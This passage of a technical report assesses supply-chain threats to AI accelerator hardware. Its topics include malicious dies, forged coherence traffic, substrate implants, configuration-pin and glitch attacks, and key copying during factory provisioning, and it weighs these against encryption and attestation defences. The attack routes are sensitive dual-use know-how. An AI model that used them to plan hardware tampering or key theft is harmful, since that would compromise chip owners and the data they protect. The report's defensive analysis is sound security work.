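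This attack targets a finished chip in a laboratory, so it isn't tampering as defined here. It still weakens the claim that packaging alone protects the links, because the laser doesn't have to reach the interposer and a package with a stiffening ring has no lid to remove.

Repeating the experiment on an H100 would be much harder. Without its heatsink, the FPGA sat at 65 to 75 °C when idle, and a GPU can use 700 watts. The method also reads one spot at a time and must average many repetitions of the same signal. A GPU reads the same model weights repeatedly, which helps the attacker, but the attacker would have to measure thousands of wires separately. The study also probed circuits that were sending data. When a GPU reads its weights, the sender is the controller die at the bottom of a memory stack, and the stack's other dies cover its back.

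### Forged coherence messages

A malicious die can do the most damage if it can send its own requests. Processors that share memory each keep local copies of data they use often. When one processor changes a value, coherence messages make the others discard their old copies. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems*, the 2021 study behind the message checkers described earlier, simulated a trojan that only reads these messages. A spy program on an uncompromised die wrote to chosen addresses, and the trojan on another die decoded the pattern of messages as ones and zeros. This hidden channel carried 4.22 megabits a second, enough to pass a 256-bit key in about 60 microseconds.

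A follow-up paper, *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (Chacon, Williams and colleagues, 2022), simulated a forging attack on a 64-core processor made of eight dies, one with a trojan beside a core. The trojan requests write access to a piece of another program's data. The other processors give up their copies, and the trojan blocks their replies from reaching its own core. It then sends false data back to memory as if the core had finished with it. Each message follows the coherence protocol, so software does not detect the attack. In the simulation, the victim program stored a 1 in the first position of a list and later read back a 5.

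The compromised die had no permission to use that memory and had never held a copy of the data. The trojan didn't have to be on the path between the victim and its memory. In a package with this design, one compromised die can endanger data anywhere in the system.

This attack is poorly suited to today's AI accelerators. The study assumes that several companies supply the dies and that any die can issue memory requests. In a B200, both GPU dies are Nvidia designs made by TSMC, and the parts from other suppliers are memory stacks. A memory stack only responds to requests, so a malicious one can read or falsify the data it stores but can't request data from the stack next to it.

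Future accelerators could more closely resemble the system in the study. Nvidia says the CPU and GPU in Vera Rubin share a single coherent pool of memory. Both chips are Nvidia's own and come in separate packages, but the resemblance would be much closer if an accelerator joined another company's processor die to such a pool.

### Power, timing and getting the data out

If someone managed to put a hostile die on the memory link, it would have to receive 24 trillion bits a second to copy all the traffic. Deric and colleagues note that modern links between dies use less than one picojoule per bit, so receiving everything would take up to 24 watts, about 3% of an H100's maximum power. A tap on 64 wires would need only about a third of a watt and be much easier to hide, but it would collect just over 1% of the data.

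An added die also needs a path to the cooler, and it sits next to a GPU that already produces hundreds of watts of heat. Timing is a stricter constraint, because each bit has a window of about 200 picoseconds and the GPU adjusts its receivers to the delay of each wire at start-up. A tap adds electrical load to the wire, and a circuit placed in the middle of the link has to receive and resend every bit. A replacement memory stack avoids both problems because it sits at the end of the wire, but it has to match the original's response times.

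Getting the data out may be the hardest part, because a hidden die has no network connection. On Occamy, some of the memory stacks' connections lead out through C4 pads, so a path off the package may exist, but someone would still have to collect the signal from the circuit board. Deric and colleagues cite experiments in which dies passed data to each other through a shared power supply. Such channels tend to be slow, and they need a receiver set up to recognize the signal.

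At 1,000 bits a second, the 70-gigabyte model would take almost 18 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second. Gu and colleagues warn that keys protecting data in transit may be in GPU memory. If so, a slow leak could still help an attacker who was also recording the encrypted PCIe traffic. Those keys are temporary, however, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say the GPU destroys them at every reset. The hostile die would have to identify the current key and send it out before it became useless.

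A die that corrupts data doesn't have to send anything out, and causing random errors would be fairly easy. Changing a model's behaviour in a chosen way would be harder, because a memory stack receives only addresses and values, with no labels to identify the model or the calculation. The attacker would need to know how that model's weights are laid out in memory, which depends on software that the operator can update at any time.

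### The cost of encrypting HBM

Encrypting the memory link would make most of these attacks far less useful. The GPU would encrypt data before sending it to HBM and decrypt it on return, using a key that stayed on the processor die. A tap, a false bridge or a malicious memory stack would then receive only encrypted data.

*CloakLM* calls the overhead of doing this on every memory access prohibitive. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security hardware for AI chips, makes a rough estimate for the H100:

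share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 operations per byte ÷ operations per second

With 3 terabytes a second of memory traffic and 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the share is about 11%. For NVLink, at 900 gigabytes a second, it is about 3%. The study also uses these figures as estimates of the share of power. They are meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude, and leave out delay and storage. An 11% overhead would be large for a company that sells chips on their performance, but probably acceptable to a customer who needed the protection.

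Dedicated circuits might be more efficient, since they only have to do encryption. The same study cites network cards with built-in encryption at up to 800 gigabits a second. Matching an H100's memory traffic would take about 30 of those cards. The RTX PRO 6000 is more direct evidence, because it encrypts traffic to memory that moves roughly 1.6 terabytes a second, about half the H100's rate. Nvidia's release notes don't state how much the encryption reduces speed or how much power it uses, but the company evidently considers these effects acceptable in a product where the memory is exposed.

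The amount of memory traffic to encrypt keeps growing, though. Nvidia gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as up to 22 terabytes a second. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting that much traffic would take over 80% of an H100's arithmetic capacity. Rubin has far more capacity than an H100, so encryption would take a much smaller share of Rubin's, but the circuits would still take up space and use power.

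Commercial pressure has already led Nvidia to drop encryption from NVLink, a more exposed link than HBM. The company did so to improve performance when it introduced a protected mode for groups of Hopper GPUs, then restored the encryption in Blackwell. HBM carries several times as much traffic as NVLink, and Nvidia considers it harder to reach, so the company seems to have less reason to accept the performance loss from encrypting it.

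The strength of the encryption also matters. Chuang and colleagues succeeded because the server processors used deterministic encryption, which saves storage and scales to large memories. Encrypting the same data differently each time requires tracking a changing value for each block, and detecting altered or outdated data requires further records. Yang and Jog report that Intel's older SGX system set aside 25% of its protected memory for this information. On an H100, the same share would be 20 gigabytes, more than a whole memory stack. A GPU could reduce this by protecting larger blocks, but it would then have to process a whole block to check a small part of it.

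Deric and colleagues suggest a defence with less overhead, in which the sending die combines its data with a random stream that the receiving die can remove. This defeats a laser attack that depends on averaging many identical signals. It wouldn't help against a hostile memory stack, because the stack would be the receiver and would need the random stream to recover the data.

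## The package substrate and its suppliers

The package substrate carries the chip's power and every signal that leaves the package, but not the memory traffic. Its maker receives a layout of all the substrate's wiring. TSMC and its contractors buy substrates from specialist companies, so the GPU's manufacturer sees only the finished substrate.

### Building a substrate layer by layer

A substrate starts with a core, a stiff sheet of glass cloth and epoxy resin that is typically 0.4 to 0.8 mm thick and has copper on both faces. Copper-plated holes 0.12 to 0.3 mm wide connect the two faces. The core's wiring is too coarse to connect to an interposer's C4 bumps, so the factory builds up layers of finer wiring on each side.

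The insulation between these layers is usually Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), which comes as a ready-made film. Manufacturers used to spray on an insulating ink, but it formed an uneven surface and lowered the yield, according to the Japanese business magazine Diamond. Unlike the core, ABF contains no woven glass, and a laser can drill it, as the Polymer Innovation Blog explains.

KLA, which sells inspection machines to chip and substrate factories, describes how a factory adds a layer:

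1. A vacuum press bonds the film to the core, and heat partly cures it.
2. A laser drills small holes, or vias, down to the copper pads below.
3. Chemical baths roughen the surface and deposit a thin "seed" of copper.
4. The factory covers the seed with a light-sensitive coating and prints the wiring pattern in it.
5. Electroplating grows copper wherever the pattern leaves the seed exposed.
6. The factory strips the coating and etches away the leftover seed, which separates the wires.

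The manufacturer then repeats the cycle for the next layer. Kyocera, one such manufacturer, offers up to ten built-up layers on each side of the core, with wires as narrow as 9 µm and gaps of 12 µm.

Each new film covers the wiring beneath it, so the best time to photograph a layer is before the next one goes on. Most factories print the wiring by direct imaging, in which a machine draws the pattern from a data file, so a false pattern would leave no altered mask for anyone to find. The most advanced substrates need steppers, which project the pattern through a mask.

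Before production starts, engineers turn the customer's layout into instructions for the drilling, imaging and inspection machines. Electrical probes test the finished substrate by touching the pads on both faces to check that each intended path conducts and that separate paths aren't connected. If an employee altered the layout before the test machine received its list of connections, the substrate could still pass the test. A customer could catch the change by testing samples against the original design, but a test for broken and shorted connections would probably miss a slightly narrowed wire or an added chip that drew almost no current.

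### Who makes the substrates

The trade press usually names Ibiden, based in Ogaki, Japan, as the leading supplier of substrates for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Unimicron, based in Taoyuan, Taiwan, is another major supplier. Their rivals include Shinko Electric and Kyocera in Japan, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea and AT&S in Austria. Nvidia doesn't publish how it divides its orders, so there are no reliable market-share figures for AI packages alone.

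Substrate supply is very tight. Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies have reserved capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan expansions for 2029 and 2030 (Wang, 2026, *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*). Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB have started expanding again, with orders in sight for the next two to three years (Wang, 2026, *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play*).

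Customers have also started paying for factories. Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, reports that AMD and Nvidia have each invested in suppliers' capacity, with substrates among their priorities. *Semiconductors Stack* (2026), a post on the blog Second Order by TKN, cites reports that Nvidia and Tesla are funding production lines at Samsung Electro-Mechanics. A customer that pays for a line is in a good position to demand security inspections there, but it isn't public whether any has done so.

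### The film and the glass cloth

Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, has more than 95% of the market for build-up film. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) cites the broadcaster TV Asahi for that figure. GII's *ABF(味之素積層膜)*, a market-research summary, gives about 96% and lists Sekisui Chemical, WaferChem and Taiyo Ink among the other producers. Ajinomoto makes the film in Kawasaki and Gunma and plans to open a third plant, in Gifu, in 2032.

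The ABF business is small compared with the industry that depends on it. Ajinomoto's electronic materials division, which mostly sells ABF, had sales of ¥100.7 billion (about $640 million) in the year to March 2026. TSMC's packaging revenue for 2025 was around twenty times as large.

ABF film doesn't seem to be the main shortage. Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, expects to meet demand until 2030 and has rejected the idea of simply using the company's dominance to charge more, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. But Ajinomoto has told substrate makers that it will raise prices by 30% from the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%*.

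Glass cloth is scarcer. Large packages need a type that expands very little when heated, so that the substrate warps less beneath the silicon. The best-known version, T-Glass from the Japanese company Nittobo, expands about half as much as ordinary glass fibre. Nittobo and a few others supply most of this cloth because it is hard to develop the glass recipe, weave the cloth very thin and pass customers' approval tests, according to DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026). Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech are expanding into the high-end market.

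The shortage of high-end fiberglass cloth should last through 2027, according to Wang (2026) in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*. Nittobo is investing another ¥20 billion and expects its T-Glass capacity in fiscal 2029 to be 3.6 times that of fiscal 2025, according to Li (2026) in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. That is average growth of about 38% a year, but shortages persist.

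Sources disagree about what most limits substrate production. Wu (2026) identifies equipment as the bottleneck in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*. A month later, *Semiconductors Stack* reported that manufacturers saw materials, especially glass cloth, as the greater risk. Unimicron's chairman, Sam Hsieh, also describes critical shortages of upstream materials in AsiaAI.FYI's *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (2026).

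### Chokepoints and insertion points

Ajinomoto is one of the clearest supply chokepoints in the chip industry, but it is a poor insertion point. A supply chokepoint is a company or material that production can't continue without and that customers can't quickly replace. An insertion point is a stage of production at which someone could make a deliberate, hidden change to the hardware.

A supplier can use a chokepoint without tampering with anything. In August 2026 Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut their supply of film by 30% (James 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). China makes less than 5% of the film it needs. A cut like that can leave factories idle, and the customers know about it immediately.

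A film maker that wanted to tamper would know very little about the chips. Diamond notes that Ajinomoto sells to substrate makers, not directly to chipmakers. No film maker needs a circuit layout to do its work. A film maker couldn't usefully hide a chip in the film, because it wouldn't know where the substrate maker would put the wires. But it could change the resin so that the insulation cracked, peeled or leaked current. KLA warns that even accidental air gaps in the film can lead to short circuits.

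Bad film has the same limits as bad underfill, but it might be a little easier to aim at a particular victim. Ajinomoto develops film for each customer, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), so someone could alter the version that goes to one substrate maker. The company makes the varnish itself but outsources other steps, so some of the people who handle the film work for other companies.

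| Supplier | What it needs to know | If it stopped deliveries | If it tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-cloth maker | Thickness and type of glass | Core production would fall | Warping, cracks, early failure |
| Film maker | Required properties of the film | Most high-end substrate production would stop | Leakage current, cracks, early failure |
| Substrate maker | Complete wiring layout | Its customers would need another approved source | Rerouted signals, false pin settings, hidden parts |

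The substrate maker's layout shows nothing of the logic inside the GPU and may not label the wires, but an engineer could still work out what many of them do. Fast links run as pairs of wires of matching length, and power flows through wide sheets of copper. Circuit board designers also need a list of what each solder ball does, and an engineer with that list could use the layout to trace the balls to the pads under the interposer.

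### What the substrate's signals offer an attacker

A substrate normally has no transistors, so its wiring has the same basic limits as a passive interposer's. The table shows what changed wiring could do alone and with a hidden chip. Nobody has publicly demonstrated these attacks on a GPU substrate, so the table, like the other assessments of AI packages here, is inferred from what the signals do.

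| Signal | Changed wiring alone | With a hidden chip | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Weaken the supply | Measure the GPU's activity or disturb its supply | Very large currents |
| Reset, clock and configuration | Hold a pin at the wrong level | Change a pin at a chosen moment | Checks inside the die |
| Debug port | Connect it somewhere it shouldn't go | Send commands to it | Fuses that disable or lock the port |
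| Start-up firmware | Stop the GPU from starting | Alter the firmware as the GPU reads it | Signature checks |
| PCIe and NVLink | Cause errors or slow the link | Copy or alter traffic | High speed, and encryption where it is on |

Configuration pins are the most interesting target for an attacker who changes the wiring. Many chips choose settings at start-up by reading the voltage on these pins, and a single wire can hold one at the wrong voltage.

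Game consoles provide real examples. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, USENIX, 2025), a review of more than fifty circuit-board attacks, describes how hackers grounded one processor pin on the original Xbox. The console then started from memory the hackers could rewrite, rather than from Microsoft's secret start-up code. On a later Xbox, Microsoft protected the disc drive's firmware with a wire inside a chip package that held a "write protect" pin at ground. Hackers drilled into the package and cut the wire. A company that makes the package wiring could get the same result by leaving out such a connection.

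A GPU should be harder to compromise through its substrate. The H100 checks its firmware's signature before running it, and most processors, according to Harrison and colleagues, have fuses that can permanently disable the debug port. New wiring in the substrate can't restore a blown fuse inside the die. How much this protects a given GPU depends on whether any pin can override the internal setting, which Nvidia doesn't disclose.

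The fast links carry more valuable data. Operators usually load a model's weights into the GPU over PCIe, so one link carries the whole model in a single stream. NVLink carries the intermediate results of models that run on several GPUs, and sometimes their weights. But each of the H100's 72 NVLink lanes carries 100 gigabits a second in two-bit symbols, each lasting about 20 picoseconds, roughly a tenth as long as a bit on an HBM wire. A hidden chip that could read or resend such signals would need good analogue circuits and a fair amount of power, and tapping one lane would collect at most 1/72 of the GPU's NVLink traffic.

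The advantage of a chip on the PCIe link over a hostile die next to the GPU is that it has a route out of the package. If it could pass its own requests off as the GPU's, it could try to read the host computer's memory. Most modern processors include an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory each device can use, but a chip posing as the GPU on the GPU's link would get whatever access the GPU had. It would also have to send and receive PCIe signals at full speed without disturbing the real traffic, which takes far more circuitry than the tiny implants in most accounts of hardware trojans.

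### Components buried in the substrate

Some substrates have components inside them. A manufacturer can cut a cavity in the core or in the built-up layers, place a part there, cover it with film and connect it with laser-drilled vias. The usual parts are capacitors, which work better close to the processor. Some designs also bury inductors or voltage-regulator chips, and Intel's EMIB puts silicon bridges in the substrate. According to Quartr's summary, Ajinomoto already makes a profit on magnetic materials, which substrate makers can use to build inductors into substrates.

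An extra or swapped part would stand out much less in a substrate that already has dozens of capacitors buried in it than in one that contains only wiring. The factory already has the cavities, the placement machines and the process for connecting buried parts. A factory that makes only wiring has no ordinary reason to have loose chips on the production line, and an X-ray that showed one inside the board would be alarming. A voltage regulator is a particularly good disguise because it contains transistors, has its own power and controls the supply that an attacker might want to disturb.

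A false part wouldn't need to be large. Its size depends more on its electrical contacts than on its logic. With Kyocera's smallest via pads, 85 µm wide, and its smallest gaps, eight contacts in two rows would fit into about 0.38 by 0.18 mm. That is about 1/78,000 of the area of the 70 by 76 mm package that Hu and colleagues built. Thickness is a tighter limit, because a built-up layer is typically only 30 to 50 µm thick. The part would have to be very thin or sit in the core.

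EMIB increases the risk further, because the company that embeds a bridge could in principle embed a different one and gain access to the traffic between dies, which can include memory traffic.

### Bloomberg's "Big Hack" reports

The best-known allegation of a hidden chip in a circuit board is "The Big Hack", a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek article. It reported that Chinese operatives had planted chips in Supermicro's server motherboards, and that the servers had reached Apple, Amazon and others. According to the article, the chips were hardly bigger than a grain of rice and looked like ordinary signal-conditioning parts. One source described a version thin enough to sit between the board's fibreglass layers. If true, that account would be the closest known precedent for a chip hidden inside a substrate.

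The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple, Amazon and Supermicro. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its boards and announced in December 2018 that the firm had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer follow-up in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Neither article was accompanied by a board or chip that outsiders could examine.

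The implant supposedly attacked the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators control a server remotely. Harrison and colleagues conclude that the article gives too little detail to analyse how the implant worked. Harrison works for Bloomberg L.P., which owns the magazine, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the criticism.

Other researchers have shown that such an implant is feasible. Trammell Hudson built a prototype that replaced a resistor on the line between the management controller and its memory chip, and changed the firmware as the controller read it. Monta Elkins attached a small microcontroller to a commercial router and used it to change the firewall's settings. *PCB-Level Trojan Insertion System* (Bhunia, 2022), a report for the US Air Force by a University of Florida researcher, describes trojans, emulated on desktop motherboards, that froze the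 computer or leaked its network data. Some were triggered by the combination of plugging in a USB device and playing audio.

These experiments support the premises of access and effect for server boards, but they aren't evidence that anyone carried out the attack Bloomberg described, and they don't fully apply to a GPU. Hudson's prototype worked because typical management controllers ran their firmware without checking a signature. The controller and its memory chip are also on the server's main board, outside the GPU package, so a substrate maker can't reach the wires between them.

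### Why encrypted links defeat most implants

Harrison and colleagues argue that researchers focus too much on finding implants and too little on designing systems in which implants are useless. Two chips that can both do cryptography can use keys to prove their identities, then encrypt what they send and attach a code that exposes any change. An implant on the wire between them would see only encrypted data, and the receiver would reject anything the implant altered.

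Encryption protects the data equally well whether the implant is the size of a coin or a speck of dust, and whether it sits on the surface or between layers. An inspector has to worry about these differences. Encryption also protects the system throughout its working life, whereas a factory inspection checks it at only one moment.

The argument assumes that attackers can't get inside the chips at either end. Harrison and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because features on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a die, so tampering with a board takes cheaper tools and less knowledge. If encryption forces an attacker to tamper with the die instead, the attack becomes much more expensive.

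To test the idea, they sorted past and proposed attacks by the design failure that made each one possible. Five of their categories cover failures such as unsigned firmware, unencrypted secrets and unauthenticated components. A sixth covers attacks that would work even against a design without those failures. Most of the attacks, including nearly all the well-known ones, fall into the first five. The Xbox is their best evidence. Hackers repeatedly broke the first two generations through design mistakes, but they found no known board attack on the Xbox One, which is designed to treat every signal from outside its main chip as untrusted.

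### How far the argument applies to substrates

The argument applies well to the links that leave a GPU package, which start and end on silicon dies and only pass through the substrate. If PCIe is encrypted from die to die, a chip hidden in the substrate gives an attacker no more information than one on the server board. The same is true of NVLink on Blackwell. Signed firmware gives similar protection against a chip that alters the start-up code.

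But on both Hopper and Blackwell, the encryption is part of Nvidia's confidential computing, an optional mode that many operators leave off. In Hopper's protected mode for groups of GPUs, Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted, so a substrate implant could in principle read NVLink traffic in plaintext. Encryption also depends on the keys staying secret, and a chip receives its permanent keys at a factory.

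The larger problem is where to draw the boundary between trusted and untrusted hardware. Harrison and colleagues draw it around the die, which leaves the substrate outside, so the designer has to protect anything that crosses the boundary. For HBM traffic, Nvidia draws it around the whole package and leaves the traffic unencrypted. This doesn't help a malicious substrate maker in a CoWoS package, but in an EMIB package the unencrypted traffic would pass through a part that the substrate maker built.

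Tampering with a circuit board costs less than tampering with a die, but the saving is also smaller for a substrate. Kyocera's narrowest substrate wires are about a tenth as wide as an ordinary circuit-board trace, though still about 90 times as wide as the space one H100 transistor takes up. Tampering with a finished substrate is therefore harder than soldering a chip to a server board. Fine wiring is much less of an obstacle for an employee of the manufacturer, who already has the machines and the layout.

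### What encryption can't protect

Cryptography needs a processor at both ends of a wire. Power lines and simple reset lines don't have that, so a GPU has to accept whatever voltage arrives on them.

Attackers can use this to disrupt a security check. On the Xbox 360, hackers sent a very short pulse down the reset line just as the processor compared two values, which made it register a false match. Brief changes to the supply voltage have had similar effects on several common microcontrollers, including some with a feature advertised as a defence. Microsoft eventually stopped the Xbox attack by repeating the checks, adding random delays and filtering the reset signal inside the die. A GPU designer can use the same defences, whatever the substrate contains.

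Disturbing a GPU's main power supply from a tiny hidden chip would be difficult. If an H100 draws 700 amperes and loses 50 millivolts in the wiring, pulling the voltage down by another 10 millivolts would take about 140 amperes. At Occamy's limit of 540 milliamperes per C4 pad, the hidden chip would need about 260 contacts. This estimate covers only a steady change. A very brief dip, or a dip on a small separate supply such as that for a clock circuit, could take less current.

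A hidden chip could also measure the power supply to extract keys, because a processor's power use varies with the data it handles. Harrison and colleagues distinguish leaks that reveal a key after a few measurements from those that take many thousands of operations. Designers have to eliminate the first kind but can limit the second by changing keys often and using permanent keys rarely. On a GPU, the attacker would also have to pick out the faint signal of one cryptographic operation from hundreds of amperes drawn by other activity.

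Altering the wiring can interfere with analogue and control signals without adding a chip. Harrison and colleagues cite a simulation in which a circuit-board trace was doubled in width and run beside another for a long distance, and a few volts leaked between them. Error checks would reveal the damage on a data link, but a reset or interrupt line has no such check. The effect in a substrate would probably be smaller, because the simulation was of an ordinary circuit board and a GPU's signals swing by much less than the several volts common on older boards.

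Encryption also can't stop a saboteur from making a chip fail. Some researchers have proposed thinning a circuit board's traces so that electromigration breaks them at a roughly predictable time. A substrate trace weakened this way would have to survive burn-in, as a weakened interposer would. The substrate's power wires carry enough current to wear out, but they have many parallel paths, so losing one may not matter much. A reset or clock wire may have no backup, but it carries too little current to wear out quickly. A weak via or a badly bonded pad would be a more likely way to break such a wire, although the attacker would have little control over when it failed.

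Only physical inspection or measurement can find changes like these before the chip is in use. Bhunia considers board-level trojans extremely hard to detect, partly because inspectors of a commercial product often have no trustworthy reference design to compare it with. For substrates, Nvidia and its packaging partners do have a design to compare against, because they supply the layout.

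## Final test and the loading of keys

An insider at final test could do damage without changing any wiring, by altering data such as a pass limit, a fuse or a key. Test machines reach a GPU's internal circuits through access points built for testing, and factories commonly write a chip's permanent settings and keys while it is on the tester. X-rays of the package would show nothing wrong, because every die, wire and bump would be genuine and in its proper place.

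Tampering at this stage can let a part pass that should have failed. It can also let a chip ship in an insecure state, for example with its debug port still open. Someone can also copy or substitute a key so that a fake device passes attestation, the signed check of a chip's identity and firmware.

### What the tester does to a chip

A robotic handler presses the package into a socket. The tester looks for broken and shorted connections, measures leakage current, then applies power and checks how much the chip draws.

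To check the logic, the tester puts the chip into a test mode. A processor contains millions of one-bit storage elements, and most of them have no direct connection to the outside. In test mode they join up into long lines called scan chains, which the tester uses in a repeating cycle:

1. It shifts a pattern of ones and zeros into the chains.
2. It switches the chip back to its normal wiring for a clock tick or two, so that the logic between the storage elements processes the pattern.
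3. It shifts the results out and compares them with the correct ones.

A wrong bit indicates a faulty gate. But the same method would expose a secret key held in those storage elements, so careful designers close scan access before any key is loaded. Scan access also helps people steal designs. Rekhi and colleagues discuss logic locking, a defence in which a circuit works properly only with a secret key. They note that an attacker who can read a chip's internal registers through the scan chain can use a mathematical solver to undo this defence.

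The company uses the test results to decide how to sell each part, a process called binning. The full H100 design has 144 main processing blocks, but the version for large servers uses only 132, so Nvidia can sell a die with up to twelve faulty blocks. The factory typically records these decisions in fuses. Fuses can also hold a serial number, the oldest firmware version the chip will run, and a fingerprint of the public key the chip uses to check firmware.

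Before the chip ships, the factory programs the fuses that disable or lock the test modes and the debug port. The debug port is usually JTAG, which can let an engineer stop a processor and read its memory. The chip also needs an identity key and a certificate for it, which a factory may load at wafer sort, at final test or later.

### Passing parts that should fail

An insider could loosen a limit in the test program, skip a test or edit the recorded results. By itself, this only sends weak chips to customers, but it is more serious when it hides someone else's tampering.

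Some tampering doesn't need an accomplice at final test, since a properly run test would probably miss a narrowed interposer wire that hadn't failed yet. A hidden die that drew several watts would be easier to notice, but an accomplice could raise the current limit so that the chip passes.

A changed test limit applies to every part tested with the program, so it tends to leave a pattern, such as an unexplained rise in yield or more failures in use among chips from one site. An insider who edits the results of a few chosen parts would avoid that pattern, but a customer could still find the problem by retesting those parts elsewhere.

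### Shipping a chip in an insecure state

To use an open debug port, an attacker also needs access to the finished server, either in person or through its remote-management hardware. Nertney writes that the H100 disables JTAG while it runs in confidential mode. It isn't public whether fuses also close the port permanently for customers who leave that mode off.

Tampering with fuses can also weaken secure boot, which checks that firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. If the fuses hold the key for that check, whoever programs them decides whose firmware the chip will run.

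MITRE's *CAPEC-672* describes a related attack, in which someone alters the program that a factory loads into a chip. MITRE rates it low in likelihood and high in severity, the same as counterfeit insertion, but as requiring only medium skill. The attacker has to understand microcode (a chip's lowest-level program), the systems that track its versions, and the tools that load it. The attacker could put the altered code into single chips or a large number of them. MITRE's suggested defences include strict control over microcode and the tools that generate it.

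On a GPU, signatures block the simplest version of this attack, because a worker at a test site couldn't load their own firmware without Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in secure boot. In MITRE's example, the attacker helps write the microcode and adds a malicious instruction after engineers have verified the chip. That person would more likely work for the chip's designer than for the test site, whose staff would then unknowingly load properly signed malicious code.

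### Copying or substituting a key

An identity key is the private half of a key pair. The chip signs statements with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. A certificate is the manufacturer's signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip.

The H100's keys are 384 bits, or 48 bytes, so the private keys for a million GPUs would fit in 48 megabytes. Someone who copied a key on its way into a chip would leave the chip unaltered, and could then sign reports in that GPU's name from an unprotected machine. TEE.fail did much the same with an Intel key, but extracted it from a working server.

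A copied key is useful only if a customer connects to the false device, so the attacker would probably need to control the data centre or part of its network. The key also wouldn't decrypt recorded traffic. Nertney explains that the driver and the GPU agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side contributes a secret that never crosses the link. An attacker with the identity key would have to pose as the GPU during that exchange.

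An insider could copy a key, load one chosen in advance, put the same key into many chips, or obtain a certificate for a key that isn't in any chip. Stealing the private key used to sign the certificates would be worse, because the thief could create any number of false identities.

SIM cards are a partial precedent because they also receive secret keys during manufacture. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2015 describe an effort by British and American intelligence agencies to collect SIM keys as card makers sent them to phone companies. The agencies reportedly targeted copies of the keys held outside the cards. Gemalto, one of the card makers, concluded that the agencies had probably attacked it, but denied that this could have led to a massive theft of keys.

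### How Nvidia certifies its GPUs

According to Nertney, each H100 has a unique private identity key burned into its fuses. Nvidia keeps the public key, and the manufacturing process destroys all other copies of the private key. Gu and colleagues report, based on Nvidia's patents, that only one security processor on the die can read the fused key.

The GPU doesn't sign its attestation reports with the identity key directly. At each full reset it derives an attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the chain:

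| Certificate | Where the customer's software gets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The key that signs reports |
| Device identity | GPU | The key in the fuses |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's driver | The authority that certifies each GPU |
| Model | Nvidia's driver | The next authority up |
| Root | Nvidia's driver, then replaced by a trusted local copy | Nvidia itself |

To check a GPU, the customer's software sends it a random number of at least 128 bits, so that an old report won't be accepted as new. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records. The software verifies every signature, checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes.

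This check might detect some wrong fuse settings, because at start-up the H100 measures certain security fuses set at manufacture and derives the attestation key from the result. Nvidia doesn't publish which fuses these are.

The provisioner certificate matters most at the factory. Whoever can use the matching private key can create a GPU identity that customers' software will accept until Nvidia revokes it. Nvidia hasn't made public how it protects this step. The unknowns include:

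- whether the die generates its own identity key or a machine outside the die supplies it
- whether the key goes in at wafer sort, at final test or later, and in which company's building
- where the provisioner's signing key is kept and who can use it
- how Nvidia makes sure that no two chips share a key and that every certificate belongs to a real chip

Nertney's wording offers a clue to the first of these. If the key never left the die, there would be no copies to destroy, so an outside machine probably generates or at least handles it. If Nvidia loads keys at wafer sort, the companies that run final test may never handle them. Gu and colleagues say only that loading happens "during silicon manufacturing", which could mean wafer sort or final test. Nertney's paper dates from July 2023 and covers the H100, so Nvidia may handle keys differently for later chips.

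### OpenTitan's process for an untrusted test site

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, has a published process for loading keys. Stoller (2025) announced in *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* that production chips had gone to the fab.

OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* assumes that neither the wafer foundry nor the OSAT can be trusted to keep secrets. On the factory floor, the designers trust only the chip and a "provisioning appliance", a local server attached to a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a tamper-resistant computer that stores keys and uses them to sign or decrypt without releasing them. The tester carries messages between the chip and the appliance.

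The chip moves through a series of states recorded in one-time programmable memory, so it can't return to an earlier one. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines what each state allows.

| State | Scan and debug access | How the chip enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | Comes from the fab this way |
| Test unlocked | Full | With an unlock code |
| Test locked | None | From test unlocked, for transport between sites |
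| Production | None | With a test-exit code |
| Production end | None | With a test-exit code; bars any later return for repair |
| Return for repair | Full | From production, with a code unique to the chip |

Hardware blocks the loading of root secrets while the chip is in a test state, so a worker with full scan access has no root secret to read. By the time the secrets are in place, scan access is permanently closed except through the repair state.

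OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* describes a more recent version of the process, which runs roughly as follows:

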